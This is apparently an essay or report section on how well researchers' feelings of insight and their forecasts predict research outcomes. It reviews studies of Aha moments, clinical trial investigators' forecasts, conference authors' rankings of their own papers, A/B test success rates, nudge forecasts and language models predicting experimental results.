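The feeling of insight can be informative on average even if irrelevant things sometimes cause it. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, half of them right, and has an Aha moment about 60 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. That is 30 right ideas and 10 wrong ones, so 75 percent of the ideas that come with an Aha moment are right. Now suppose that drawing a neat diagram also causes an Aha moment for 30 percent of ideas, whether they are right or wrong. The feeling now comes with 36 right ideas and 22 wrong ones, so 62 percent are right. That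 is still better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but the researcher can't tell which Aha moments came from the diagram. If only 10 of the 100 ideas had been right, the 62 percent would have been 15 percent.

### Judging how good an idea is

Many research decisions have no single correct answer, such as which of several questions to work on. In *The Aha! Glow* (2026), McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues tested whether insight is equally informative on open-ended tasks. They recruited 100 people online, gave them 30 three-word puzzles, and asked them for creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each response, participants rated the strength of their insight from 0 to 10. Two judges, who did not see these ratings, scored how creative the uses were.

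The strength of a person's feeling of insight accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in whether their answers to the word puzzles were right, but only about 3 percent of the variation in the judges' scores on the creative task. Each extra point of insight raised people's ratings of their own ideas by 0.27 on a five-point scale, but raised the judges' scores by only 0.08. Ideas that felt like insights were slightly better, but people greatly overestimated the difference.

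The contrast between the tasks may be smaller than these figures suggest. Judges' opinions of creativity are less reliable than an answer key, which makes any correlation with them look weaker. Participants also had to enter a guess when they couldn't solve a word puzzle. Such guesses would mostly be wrong and come with little feeling of insight, so some of the 35 percent may only show that people know when they are guessing.

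The strength of an insight was much more informative for comparing one person's answers than for comparing different people. When someone's insight was one point stronger than usual for them, the odds that their answer was right nearly doubled. But people whose insights were one point stronger on average had only 13 percent better odds of being right. On the creative task, people who reported stronger insights overall did not have detectably better ideas.

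### Choosing among one's own ideas

Circus performers are also poor judges of their own work. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would receive new acts. Roberto (2016), in *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*, reports that Berg compared the predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. According to CU Management, a trade publication, creators overestimated how well their own acts would do but judged other creators' acts better than managers did, partly because they saw the value of unusual ones. Making acts seems to have helped them judge, but not enough to make them objective about their own.

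Someone who overrates all their ideas by the same amount can still choose the best one. In five later experiments, Berg tested whether people can identify their best idea (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019). Participants thought of three initial solutions to a problem, such as how to keep people from falling asleep in self-driving cars. They ranked the ideas by how creative they could become, and then developed them. Their rankings held up when they developed the ideas only briefly, but after longer work, the idea they had ranked second tended to turn out best. Independent raters found the second-ranked ideas more abstract than the first-ranked ones, so people may have undervalued ideas whose potential was harder to see at the start. Berg suggested developing two ideas instead of one.

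In 2010 Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe studied people who thought of ideas alone and then selected from their own lists. The participants did poorly at picking creative ideas, mainly because they preferred feasible and desirable ideas to original ones. Asking them to rate every idea first did not help. Telling them to choose creative or original ideas did make their choices more original, but they were less satisfied with those choices, which were also rated less effective. Depending on the goal, a researcher who prefers a feasible project to an original one may be choosing sensibly.

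Rietzschel and his coauthors note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but that earlier studies had found no link between how many ideas people produced and how good their selected ideas were.

### From puzzles to research

The feeling of insight is probably less reliable for research ideas than for word puzzles. Every word puzzle has an answer, usually a word the person already knows, while a research problem may have no solution of the kind the researcher is looking for. Someone who thinks of "apple" can test it against "crab", "pine" and "sauce" almost instantly, so the feeling of certainty may partly come from a successful check. Poincaré could not check his idea on the bus, and some research ideas take years to test. Researchers know far more about their subjects than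 the students knew about magic tricks, but they find out much more slowly whether they were right.

In their other study, McGuinness and colleagues reanalyzed diaries that 45 physicists and 53 professional writers had kept for two weeks. Each evening, participants described their most creative idea of the day, reported whether it had felt like an Aha moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

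| Ideas | First rating | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, with Aha moment | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |
| Writers, with Aha moment | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |

The lead of the writers' Aha ideas over their other ideas fell from 1.12 points to 0.26, while the physicists' fell only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because physics problems, like word puzzles, more often have one correct answer. They acknowledge that the two groups also differed in other ways and that physicists do open-ended work too, such as developing new theories. If their explanation is right, a physicist's sudden certainty that a calculation will work deserves more trust than an equally sudden certainty that a new theory is worth developing.

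The physicists rated how creative their ideas were, not whether they were true, and a false theory can be very creative. They also rated their own ideas both times, so the same bias could explain a lasting preference. McGuinness and colleagues propose that future studies compare such ratings with those of independent experts in the same field.

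## How researchers do when they forecast their own studies

The physicists who rated their own ideas twice had no outside check on either rating. A clinical trial provides one, because its result does not depend on how promising the investigator found the treatment. Benjamin and colleagues compared investigators' confidence in their own trials with the results. Their survey is the most direct evidence available on how far to trust researchers' confidence in their own untested work.

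### Investigators and their own clinical trials

Between 2013 and 2017, Benjamin and colleagues searched a public registry every month for new trials that had not started recruiting patients. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 trials, and 740 (16.7 percent) gave forecasts. By June 2019, Benjamin's team knew the main result of 104 of these trials, the final recruitment of 281, and, for 536, whether they had closed by the end date their investigators first registered.

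| | Main result | Recruitment | Finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Actual success rate | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from always giving the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The investigators were overconfident about all three outcomes, by 16, 36 and 59 percentage points. On the main result, their forecasts scored no better than a forecast of 50 percent every time. On the other two, their forecasts scored far worse than the success rate of similar trials would have. A third of the investigators gave their trials at least a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, but only about one trial in seven did.

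The AUC for the investigators' forecasts of the main result was 0.76, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. More confident investigators were more likely to be right about it, even though their forecasts were too high. For forecasts of finishing on time, the AUC was barely above 0.5.

After correction for overconfidence, the forecasts of the main result contain useful information, but the forecasts of recruitment and timing contain almost none. The average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates was 0.064 for the main result, 0.150 for recruitment and 0.406 for timing. Subtracting these from the Brier scores gives roughly what the forecasts would have scored with each stated probability replaced by the true success rate of trials given that probability. The corrected scores are 0.19, 0.23 and 0.11, compared with 0.25, 0.24 and 0.12 for giving every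 trial the average success rate of its group.

Some of the highest forecasts suggest a misunderstanding of how trials work. Researchers often design a trial to have 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the treatment works as well as they assumed. Even an investigator who is sure of that assumption should forecast about 80 percent, but 22 percent of investigators forecast 90 percent or more for their main result. At the other extreme, about 6 percent thought they had at most a 10 percent chance of recruiting enough patients, and Benjamin and colleagues question whether anyone should start a trial they don't expect to finish.

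### What "more likely than not" is worth

The percentages that Benjamin and colleagues reported are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for an investigator's optimism. Investigators gave 61 of the 104 trials (58.7 percent) a better than even chance on the main result, and 34 of those 61 (56 percent) succeeded. Since 45 trials succeeded in all, 11 of the other 43 must have succeeded.

| Forecast for the main result | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
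|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 34 | 27 | 61 |
| 50% or below | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| All trials | 45 | 59 | 104 |

Investigators gave forecasts above 50 percent for 76 percent of the successful trials (34 of 45) and 46 percent of the failed ones (27 of 59). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. For forecasts of 50 percent or below, the ratio is about 0.45. Overall, 43 percent of trials succeeded, compared with 56 percent of those with forecasts above 50 percent and 26 percent of the rest.

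A lack of optimism was therefore the stronger signal, because it cut the odds by more than half while optimism did not double them. This makes sense if investigators have many reasons to express confidence in their own trial and few to express doubt.

Both ratios are uncertain because they come from only 104 trials. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.3 for the first and from 0.26 to 0.79 for the second. The lower group also mixes doubters with people who had no opinion, because 50 percent was the most common answer. Using the ratios elsewhere, for instance on a grant application, would also require assuming that applicants judge their projects about as well as these investigators did.

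The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.2 for optimism about recruitment and 1.05 for optimism about finishing on time, so an investigator's assurance that a trial will meet its deadline is almost no evidence that it will. Doubts about recruitment were more informative. Of the 46 trials whose investigators put their chance of recruiting enough patients at 50% or less, about 39 fell short.

Parts of the study's design could make the investigators look like worse forecasters than they are. A trial that closed one day late or one patient short counted as a failure. The investigators had no reward for accuracy, and nearly all of them answered in multiples of five, which suggests that they did not think very hard. Some may have wanted to project confidence regardless of what they believed.

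Other features of the study could make the investigators' forecasts look better. Trials that report early may have run more smoothly, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with published results succeed more often than the rest. The low response rate could bias the figures either way. The investigators who responded had publication records similar to those of 100 who did not, but the trials with known main results were larger and more often randomized than the nonresponders' trials.

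The survey also can't show how much of the optimism came from investigators judging their own work, because no outsiders forecast the same trials. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of neurologists in which people involved in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Cancer researchers have also been too optimistic about replications of other people's experiments. So investigators may be overconfident about research in general, not just about their own.

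### Authors predicting whether their papers will be accepted

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, which accept or reject complete papers. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of authors at one of the largest, NeurIPS 2021. A few days after the submission deadline, the organizers asked authors for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21 percent.

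The authors made 9,907 forecasts covering 6,278 papers. The median forecast was a 70 percent chance of acceptance, and the conference accepted 25.8 percent of submissions. Forecasts of up to 35 percent were quite accurate. Above that level, where the great majority of forecasts fell, the stated probability had no relation to the acceptance rate, and papers given a 90 percent chance did no better than papers given 50 percent.

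Experience helped somewhat. Authors invited to review papers for the conference had an average Brier score of 0.36, and those invited to supervise reviewers averaged 0.33. Both groups did better than authors with neither invitation, but saying 25 percent for every paper would have done better still, with a score of about 0.19.

An acceptance decision is a poor test of whether an idea is right, partly because committees decide inconsistently. The conference sent 10 percent of its papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23 percent of them. Even an author who knew exactly how good a paper was could not have been certain that it would get in, yet authors put the chance of acceptance at 100 percent in more than 5 percent of the forecasts. Despite a promise of confidentiality, some authors may also have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers or co-authors.

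Authors were better at comparing their own papers with each other. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66 percent of the time. Comparing the author's acceptance forecasts for the two papers gave very similar results. A forecast of 90 percent was therefore of little use by itself, but it was informative when the same author gave another paper 60 percent. Similarly, feelings of insight about word puzzles were much better for comparing one person's answers than for comparing people.

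It is less clear what authors are detecting when they rank their papers. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32 percent of the time, almost as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that there may be no objective ranking. Co-authors may also disagree because each knows the part of the work they did and overrates it.

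More than 30 percent of authors who responded about a paper that the conference later rejected said they thought more highly of it after reading the first reviews. This second survey had a response rate of only 12.3 percent, and people with a grievance may have been especially willing to answer.

### Authors ranking their own papers

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors at a second machine learning conference, ICML, to rank their own submissions by quality right after the deadline, and told them that the answers would not affect any decision. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. The conference accepted 38 percent of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26 percent of those they ranked lowest.

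The survey also asked authors how likely it was that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one. Their average answer was 36.6 percent, and it happened for 42.2 percent of them, based on scores from before authors replied to the reviews. That error of about 6 points is much smaller than the 42-point error at NeurIPS. One likely reason is that authors who overrate all their papers can still compare them accurately. The true figure was also fairly close to 50 percent, so authors who guessed near 50 percent would have come close without knowing much.

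Su and colleagues then used the rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores with a method called the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. If four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3 but the author ranks the third above the second, the method replaces both the 7 and the 4 with their average, 5.5. To test the method, Su and colleagues adjusted one randomly chosen review score for each paper and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other reviews. For authors with two papers, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 2.55 to 2.17.

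This improvement may overstate what authors know. Averaging two noisy scores can reduce the error even if the author ranks the papers at random, provided the papers differ less in quality than their scores differ by chance. A fair measure of authors' knowledge is how much better their rankings do than random ones.

Citations are a test that does not depend on the same reviewers. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the ranked papers. An author's highest-ranked paper received 20 citations on average, twice as many as the lowest-ranked. The ratio was about the same among accepted papers (27.4 against 13.8) and rejected ones (12.4 against 6.4). Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author.

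These averages depend heavily on a few very successful papers. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for the highest-ranked and 6 for the lowest-ranked. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Authors were good at picking out the rare paper that became heavily cited, but the difference was slight for a typical pair.

Su and colleagues also concluded that authors' rankings predict citations better than reviewers' scores do. Among accepted papers, that advantage may depend on a single paper. It had 979 citations, the most in the data, and its authors ranked it first, but its final review score was lower than those of their other submissions. If it counts once in each average, removing it leaves a gap of about 10 citations between the papers authors ranked highest and lowest, and about 11 between those reviewers scored highest and lowest. The evidence for authors' rankings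 is stronger among rejected papers, where reviewers' final scores hardly predicted citations (10.0 against 9.2).

Authors can also help their favorite papers become popular. The highest-ranked papers did not appear online noticeably earlier than the lowest-ranked, and they still led in citations when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations. They were also ahead in the first two months after the conference opened, which is probably too soon for publicity there to have produced many citations. But an author may spend the following year giving talks about a favorite paper, improving its code and building on it, which could attract citations from other people. The data don't show how much of the lead came from this effort and how much from good judgment.

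Until recently, authors had nothing to gain from ranking their papers dishonestly. ICML changed this in 2026 by using rankings to find papers that may have had poor-quality reviews. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the people supervising the reviewers see how far the authors' rankings would shift a paper's score, but not in which direction. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Rejoinder* that once rankings have consequences, authors may favor papers on which they are first author or that would help a student about to graduate. They planned to report results later in the year.

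All of these authors were judging finished papers and already knew whether their experiments had worked, so their rankings probably overstate how well researchers can choose among untested ideas.

### How often favored hypotheses survive a fair test

Few other studies have asked researchers for probabilities about their own work, but many have recorded how often researchers' hypotheses succeed. These success rates provide a base rate for judging the probability a researcher gives, but they don't measure overconfidence, because researchers may test ideas they think are unlikely to work.

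A journal accepts a registered report before anyone knows the results, so a disappointing result can't keep it from being published. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles.

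The 96 percent can't be a fair record of psychologists' hunches. If studies have 80 percent power, no more than 80 percent of them should give positive results, even if every hypothesis is true. Much of the difference probably comes from unpublished failures and from analyses that researchers adjusted until something was significant. A psychologist who learned from the journals how often hypotheses succeed would be far too optimistic about their own.

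Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons of ordinary studies with studies whose authors recorded their plans in advance, whether or not a journal had already accepted the article. In one, 64 percent of the preregistered studies had positive results, against 79 percent of the ordinary ones. In the other, the figures were 48 and 66 percent. In a different count of registered reports, cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 60 percent of results were null.

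Although 44 percent of the results were positive, more than 44 percent of the hypotheses may have been true, because studies can miss real effects. If the studies had 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 52 percent of the hypotheses were true, since 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 5 = 44. If they had only 50 percent power, about 87 percent were true. Scheel and colleagues' figures also don't include how confident the researchers were. Some researchers may choose a registered report because they doubt a hypothesis, for example when repeating someone else's surprising study, and they could have correctly predicted a negative result.

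Doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments at random only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If they follow this rule, new treatments should do better than established ones about half the time. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, tested this using 743 publicly funded trials with nearly 300,000 patients in total. They used only groups of trials that had been listed at or before the start, so that unpublished failures would be included.

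Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. On average, the new treatments improved the main outcome by about 9 percent and survival by about 5 percent. Success rates had not changed in half a century. But results may depend on who funds a trial. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of published trials, in which results favored the new treatment in 56 percent of trials with government or nonprofit funding and 74 percent of those with commercial funding. Companies might choose more promising treatments, but they might also publish their failures less often.

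"Better" in this review means better by any amount, but Benjamin and colleagues required a statistically significant difference, so the two success rates are not comparable. Whether a trial counts as a failure depends heavily on such definitions. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, sorted results into six categories, partly to separate trials that showed no worthwhile benefit from trials that were inconclusive.

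The rule about uncertainty also applies to the medical community as a whole, so individual doctors can be confident as long as other experts disagree. The even split therefore shows that the community could not predict the results, but it does not show what the people running each trial believed.

Software companies have tested far more ideas than medicine has. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see either one version of a product or a changed version, then compares what they do. In slides on the paper *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), Kohavi (2022) lists the share of experiments that succeeded as 33 percent at Microsoft, 15 percent at its search engine Bing, 10 percent at each of Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 percent at Airbnb Search.

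According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it significantly worse. Teams had built all of these features believing they would be useful. Lower success rates at Bing may partly reflect how much its staff had already improved it, since the easy gains come first. People also underrated some good ideas. One change to how Bing displayed ads raised revenue by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and nobody had recognized its value before the test.

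A successful test is less convincing when few ideas work. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas are good, and a test with 80 percent power detects 8 of them. If 2.5 percent of the other 90 appear to succeed by luck, that adds about 2.25 false successes. About 22 percent of the apparent successes are then false, which matches Kohavi's figure for companies with a 10 percent success rate. At Microsoft's success rate of 33 percent, only 6 percent of apparent successes are false.

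A success rate of 10 percent does not prove that the teams were overconfident, because a team that gave every idea a 10 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated. Dmitriev's description of the teams' beliefs suggests that they expected a higher rate, but none of these figures comes with the probabilities the teams assigned. An A/B test can be so cheap, and a good idea so valuable, that a company should test ideas it expects to fail. A low success rate would be harder to justify in clinical trials, which cost much more and expose patients to risk.

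### Why researchers expect too much

In *The Psychology of Scientific Overconfidence*, an abstract for a 2019 conference, the Princeton psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that the probabilities researchers give for the success of their own experiments show "massive miscalibration". He suggested three causes.

One reason forecasts can be too optimistic is that researchers imagine an experiment from a single participant's point of view, both with and without the treatment, so the difference seems obvious. But in many experiments, each participant experiences only one condition, and the effect has to stand out against the ordinary differences between people.

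Another possibility is that researchers are usually right about the direction of an effect, but the effect is weak, so they are wrong to conclude that the experiment will show it.

The last cause, which Kahneman calls "noise-neglect", is that people don't appreciate how small most effects are compared with random variation, or how many participants it takes to detect them.

An example shows how the three causes work together. Suppose a training exercise raises people's test scores by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary). With 50 trained people and 50 untrained, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about 17 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take nearly 400 people in each group. If instead the same 50 people took the test with and without the training, and their two scores were very closely related (a correlation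 of 0.9), the chance would be close to 90 percent. A researcher who imagines the second experiment but runs the first will be far too confident, even though the exercise works.

Kahneman added that researchers with these habits will resist negative evidence afterward. In the example, a researcher who gets a null result can reasonably say that the study was too small and that the effect is real, but could say the same if the hypothesis were false. Researchers could remove this excuse by specifying, before the experiment, the smallest effect that would matter and testing enough people to detect it.

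The abstract presents these causes as likely and gives no data on how much each contributes. They also explain only part of what Benjamin and colleagues found. Noise between patients can make an investigator too hopeful about the main result, but it has little to do with missing a deadline. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the timing errors to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

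Selection could produce overconfidence even among researchers who underestimate treatments as often as they overestimate them. An investigator with several possible treatments will usually run a trial of the one that looks best. The investigator is more likely to have overrated that treatment than the others, so forecasts for the trials that are run will be too high on average.

A 43 percent success rate is defensible, because a trial designed under real uncertainty should fail about half the time. A researcher whose trials always succeeded would probably be wasting patients' time on questions whose answers were already known. But if the uncertainty was real, the investigators should have given probabilities near 50 percent, and more than a third of them gave their main result a probability of at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent.

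A trial can be ethical even when individual experts are confident of the result. If half the experts gave a treatment a 90 percent chance and the other half gave it 10 percent, the community would be uncertain and a trial would be justified. But half of the experts would be badly wrong whatever the result, and their average Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would get by all saying 50 percent. The defense does not cover forecasts of recruitment and deadlines, since no ethical rule requires investigators to be uncertain about whether they can finish by a date they chose themselves.

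## Forecasting the results of other people's experiments

Even people with nothing to gain from an experiment tend to overestimate how well treatments work. Investigators may overrate their own trials because they want them to succeed, but that can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

It is hard to tell how much having a stake in an experiment affects the accuracy of forecasts, because the clinical investigators estimated the probability that a trial would succeed, while most outsiders have forecast the size of an effect.

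### A hundred projects on one platform

The largest collection of outsiders' forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite other people to predict its results. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk given while the site was being built, Vivalt listed several uses for such predictions. They could help researchers decide which treatments to test. They could also make a finding of no effect, which journals are reluctant to publish, more interesting if people had predicted a large effect.

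In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects that researchers posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts. *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a survey that invited people to predict the forecasters' accuracy, reports that results were available for 66 of the projects, which had received about 34,000 of the forecasts.

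On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. Their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect, so the treatments they expected to have larger effects generally did. As a group, they therefore had useful discrimination despite poor calibration, as the clinical investigators did for their main results. The 34 projects without results could be different, for instance if researchers are slower to report disappointing findings, in which case the true overestimate would be larger.

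Overestimating an effect can lead researchers to recruit too few participants. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large as expected takes four times as many people. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend that researchers planning a study shrink forecasts toward smaller effects and give more weight to forecasters with good records.

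Some of the optimism may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt collected forecasts for three registered reports and randomly varied how they asked for them. Most changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the answer slider covered a wider range. Someone without a firm opinion may take the ends of the slider as a hint about which answers are plausible.

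In the experiment described in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, some forecasters learned that a small pilot of the same trial had found no effect, but they were still unrealistically optimistic about the full trial. Those who considered themselves more expert in the subject seemed especially reluctant to change their forecasts.

### Whether expertise and confidence help

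Academics on the platform were slightly more accurate than other people, but those with expertise in a study's field were no more accurate than those without it. An earlier experiment had a similar result. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online earned points by alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, under 18 incentives. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the other 15. According to Vivalt's talk, full professors, graduate students and online workers were about equally accurate. Vivalt added that the comparison may not be entirely fair to the professors, since the online workers had experience with such tasks.

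Experts may also give too much weight to the effects they study. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalyzed the economists' forecasts from this experiment. The economists expected paying people two weeks late to lower their scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by only 25, from 2,029 to 2,004. Bowen found that the economists did no better than a rule that ignored psychology and drew straight lines between the three results they had already seen.

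People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In posts about the paper, Vivalt (2025) explained that overconfident individuals accounted for this result, which the researchers could see because the platform tracks people across studies. Suppose Cara is always very confident and misses by 0.3 standard deviations on average, while Dan is always unsure and misses by 0.1. In their combined forecasts, high confidence goes with large errors. But each person's confidence stays the same, so it can't show which of that person's forecasts are more accurate.

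This result doesn't contradict Benjamin and colleagues' finding that investigators with higher forecasts for their main result were right more often. Those investigators were saying how likely the treatment was to work, while the platform's users were saying how much to trust their own estimates, and someone can be very confident that an effect is close to zero. The platform's finding is evidence of overprecision, and it doesn't mean that a high probability of success is a bad sign.

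Past accuracy was a better guide to how well someone would forecast than confidence was. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of consistently good "superforecasters". Members of a paid panel also did better than other users, but people who made many forecasts without being on the panel did not, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. DellaVigna (2025) shared a September 2025 call for new panelists that offered $400 a year plus a $300 bonus for high accuracy. Since people apply to join, it is hard to tell whether such a panel does well because of the money or because of who applies.

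### Forecasts of many treatments at once

Some experiments test dozens of treatments on the same outcome, which gives forecasters many chances to be right or wrong. Bowen analyzed three sets of forecasts about nudges, which are inexpensive attempts to influence people's choices without restricting them.

In the first experiment, researchers tried 53 nudges to get customers of a gym chain to exercise more. Ninety practitioners from behavioral science companies predicted the effect of each one. In the second, Walmart customers received one of 22 text-message treatments encouraging them to get a flu vaccine, and 24 professors and graduate students made the forecasts. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos assembled the third set, which consisted of 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that use behavioral science to improve public programs. They asked 237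 people from universities, nonprofits, government agencies and nudge units to forecast the results of 14 randomly chosen trials each.

| | Gym visits per week | Flu vaccinations per 100 people | Nudge-unit trials (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average effect | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Average squared error of the forecasts | 6.0 | 64.2 | 54.6 |
| Average squared error from always predicting no effect | 0.03 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

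The gym nudges increased exercise by about one visit every six weeks, one-fifteenth of what the practitioners expected. The practitioners overestimated the effect of all 53 nudges. In each of the three studies, a forecast of zero effect for every nudge would have had a much lower average squared error than the experts' forecasts.

That comparison is harsh in two ways. Squaring the errors gives a few wild forecasts a lot of weight, especially in the flu study, which had 24 forecasters. A prediction of no effect is also useless for choosing among treatments because it scores them all the same. The experts may have known something about which nudges were better even though they badly misjudged how much any nudge would do.

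DellaVigna and Linos noticed that forecasters who had run more nudge trials were less biased. Bowen estimated that people who had never run one overestimated the effects by about 3.6 points, those who had run one to five by about 2.9, and those who had run more than five by 2.2. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Even the most experienced group expected more than twice the actual effect, so running trials probably reduces the optimism but doesn't eliminate it.

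None of the forecasters needed these particular nudges to succeed, but many made a living from behavioral science, so they may have had a stake in nudges working in general. Bowen also suggests that people focus on the treatment in the question and forget everything else that affects behavior. One gym treatment was to tell people they were "gritty", but their work schedules, their moods and the weather also affected how often they went to the gym over the next four weeks. Kahneman gives a similar explanation for why researchers overrate their own experiments, and both explanations could hold even if nobody wanted the treatment to work.

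### What averaging can and can't correct

Averaging several people's forecasts is an easy way to improve them, but it corrects only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose a treatment raises vaccination rates by 2 points, and four people forecast increases of 1, 4, 6 and 9 points. Their errors are −1, 2, 4 and 7, and the average of the squared errors is 17.5. The average forecast is 5, so its error is 3 and its squared error is 9. Averaging removes 8.5 of the 17.5 because the lower forecasts partly cancel the higher ones, and the remaining 9 comes from the group's shared optimism.

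Asking more people soon helps very little. If forecasters were drawn at random from a large population like these four, the expected squared error would be 17.5 for one person, 9.9 for the average of ten and 9.1 for the average of a hundred, and it would never fall below 9. Removing the remaining error requires knowing from past studies how optimistic such groups usually are. If effects have typically been 40 percent as large as the average forecast, multiplying this group's average of 5 by 0.4 gives the right answer, 2.

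The same arithmetic shows how much averaging could have helped the experts in the three nudge studies. In the gym study, the average error was 2.32 visits, which squares to 5.4, so averaging any number of such forecasts would have removed only about a tenth of the squared error of 6.0. The flu forecasts varied much more, so averaging could have removed as much as 58 of their squared error of 64. But averaging would still have left a squared error of 5.8 in the flu study and 11.4 in the nudge-unit study. Both are worse than predicting no effect, although the difference in the flu study is small enough to be due to chance.

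Shrinking everyone's forecasts doesn't help if the group is wrong about which treatment is better. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives an example from an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many people tried to return them.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
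| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

People returned wallets more often when they contained more money. The economists predicted the return rate for the fullest wallets exactly, but they expected money to make little difference or slightly discourage returns. Multiplying all three forecasts by the same number would not have corrected their order.

Across many studies, crowds do somewhat better than this. Evans and colleagues collected 104 papers with human forecasts of social science results. For pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, they checked whether the pooled forecasts correctly predicted which policy did better in the experiment. Some ways of pooling the forecasts beat guessing, but Evans and colleagues describe performance on certain tasks as only weak to moderate.

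### Language models as forecasters

A language model doesn't benefit when an experiment succeeds, and it has been trained on far more studies than any person has read. BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024, was an early comparison of models with human experts. Models and neuroscientists had to pick a study's real abstract over a version with altered results. The models were right about 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists about 63 percent. Choosing between two written results is easier than forecasting one from scratch, and an abstract may contain other clues about which version is real.

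In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to predict 469 effects from 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had the model simulate how different Americans would answer after seeing each version of the survey material, then compared the simulated answers, rather than asking it for the effects directly.

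In an earlier version of *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between a model's predicted effects and the actual ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The model could have memorized published results, so they also tested it on unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training data, and it was still highly accurate. However, correlation mostly measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the results, so forecasts that were exactly twice the true effects would have a perfect correlation of 1.

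In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) measured how far AI models' forecasts of effect sizes were from the actual results. The study used plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, and the first public results of those experiments appeared in 2026. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. Each model worked from the registered plan, without web access, and forecast only results released after its training data ended.

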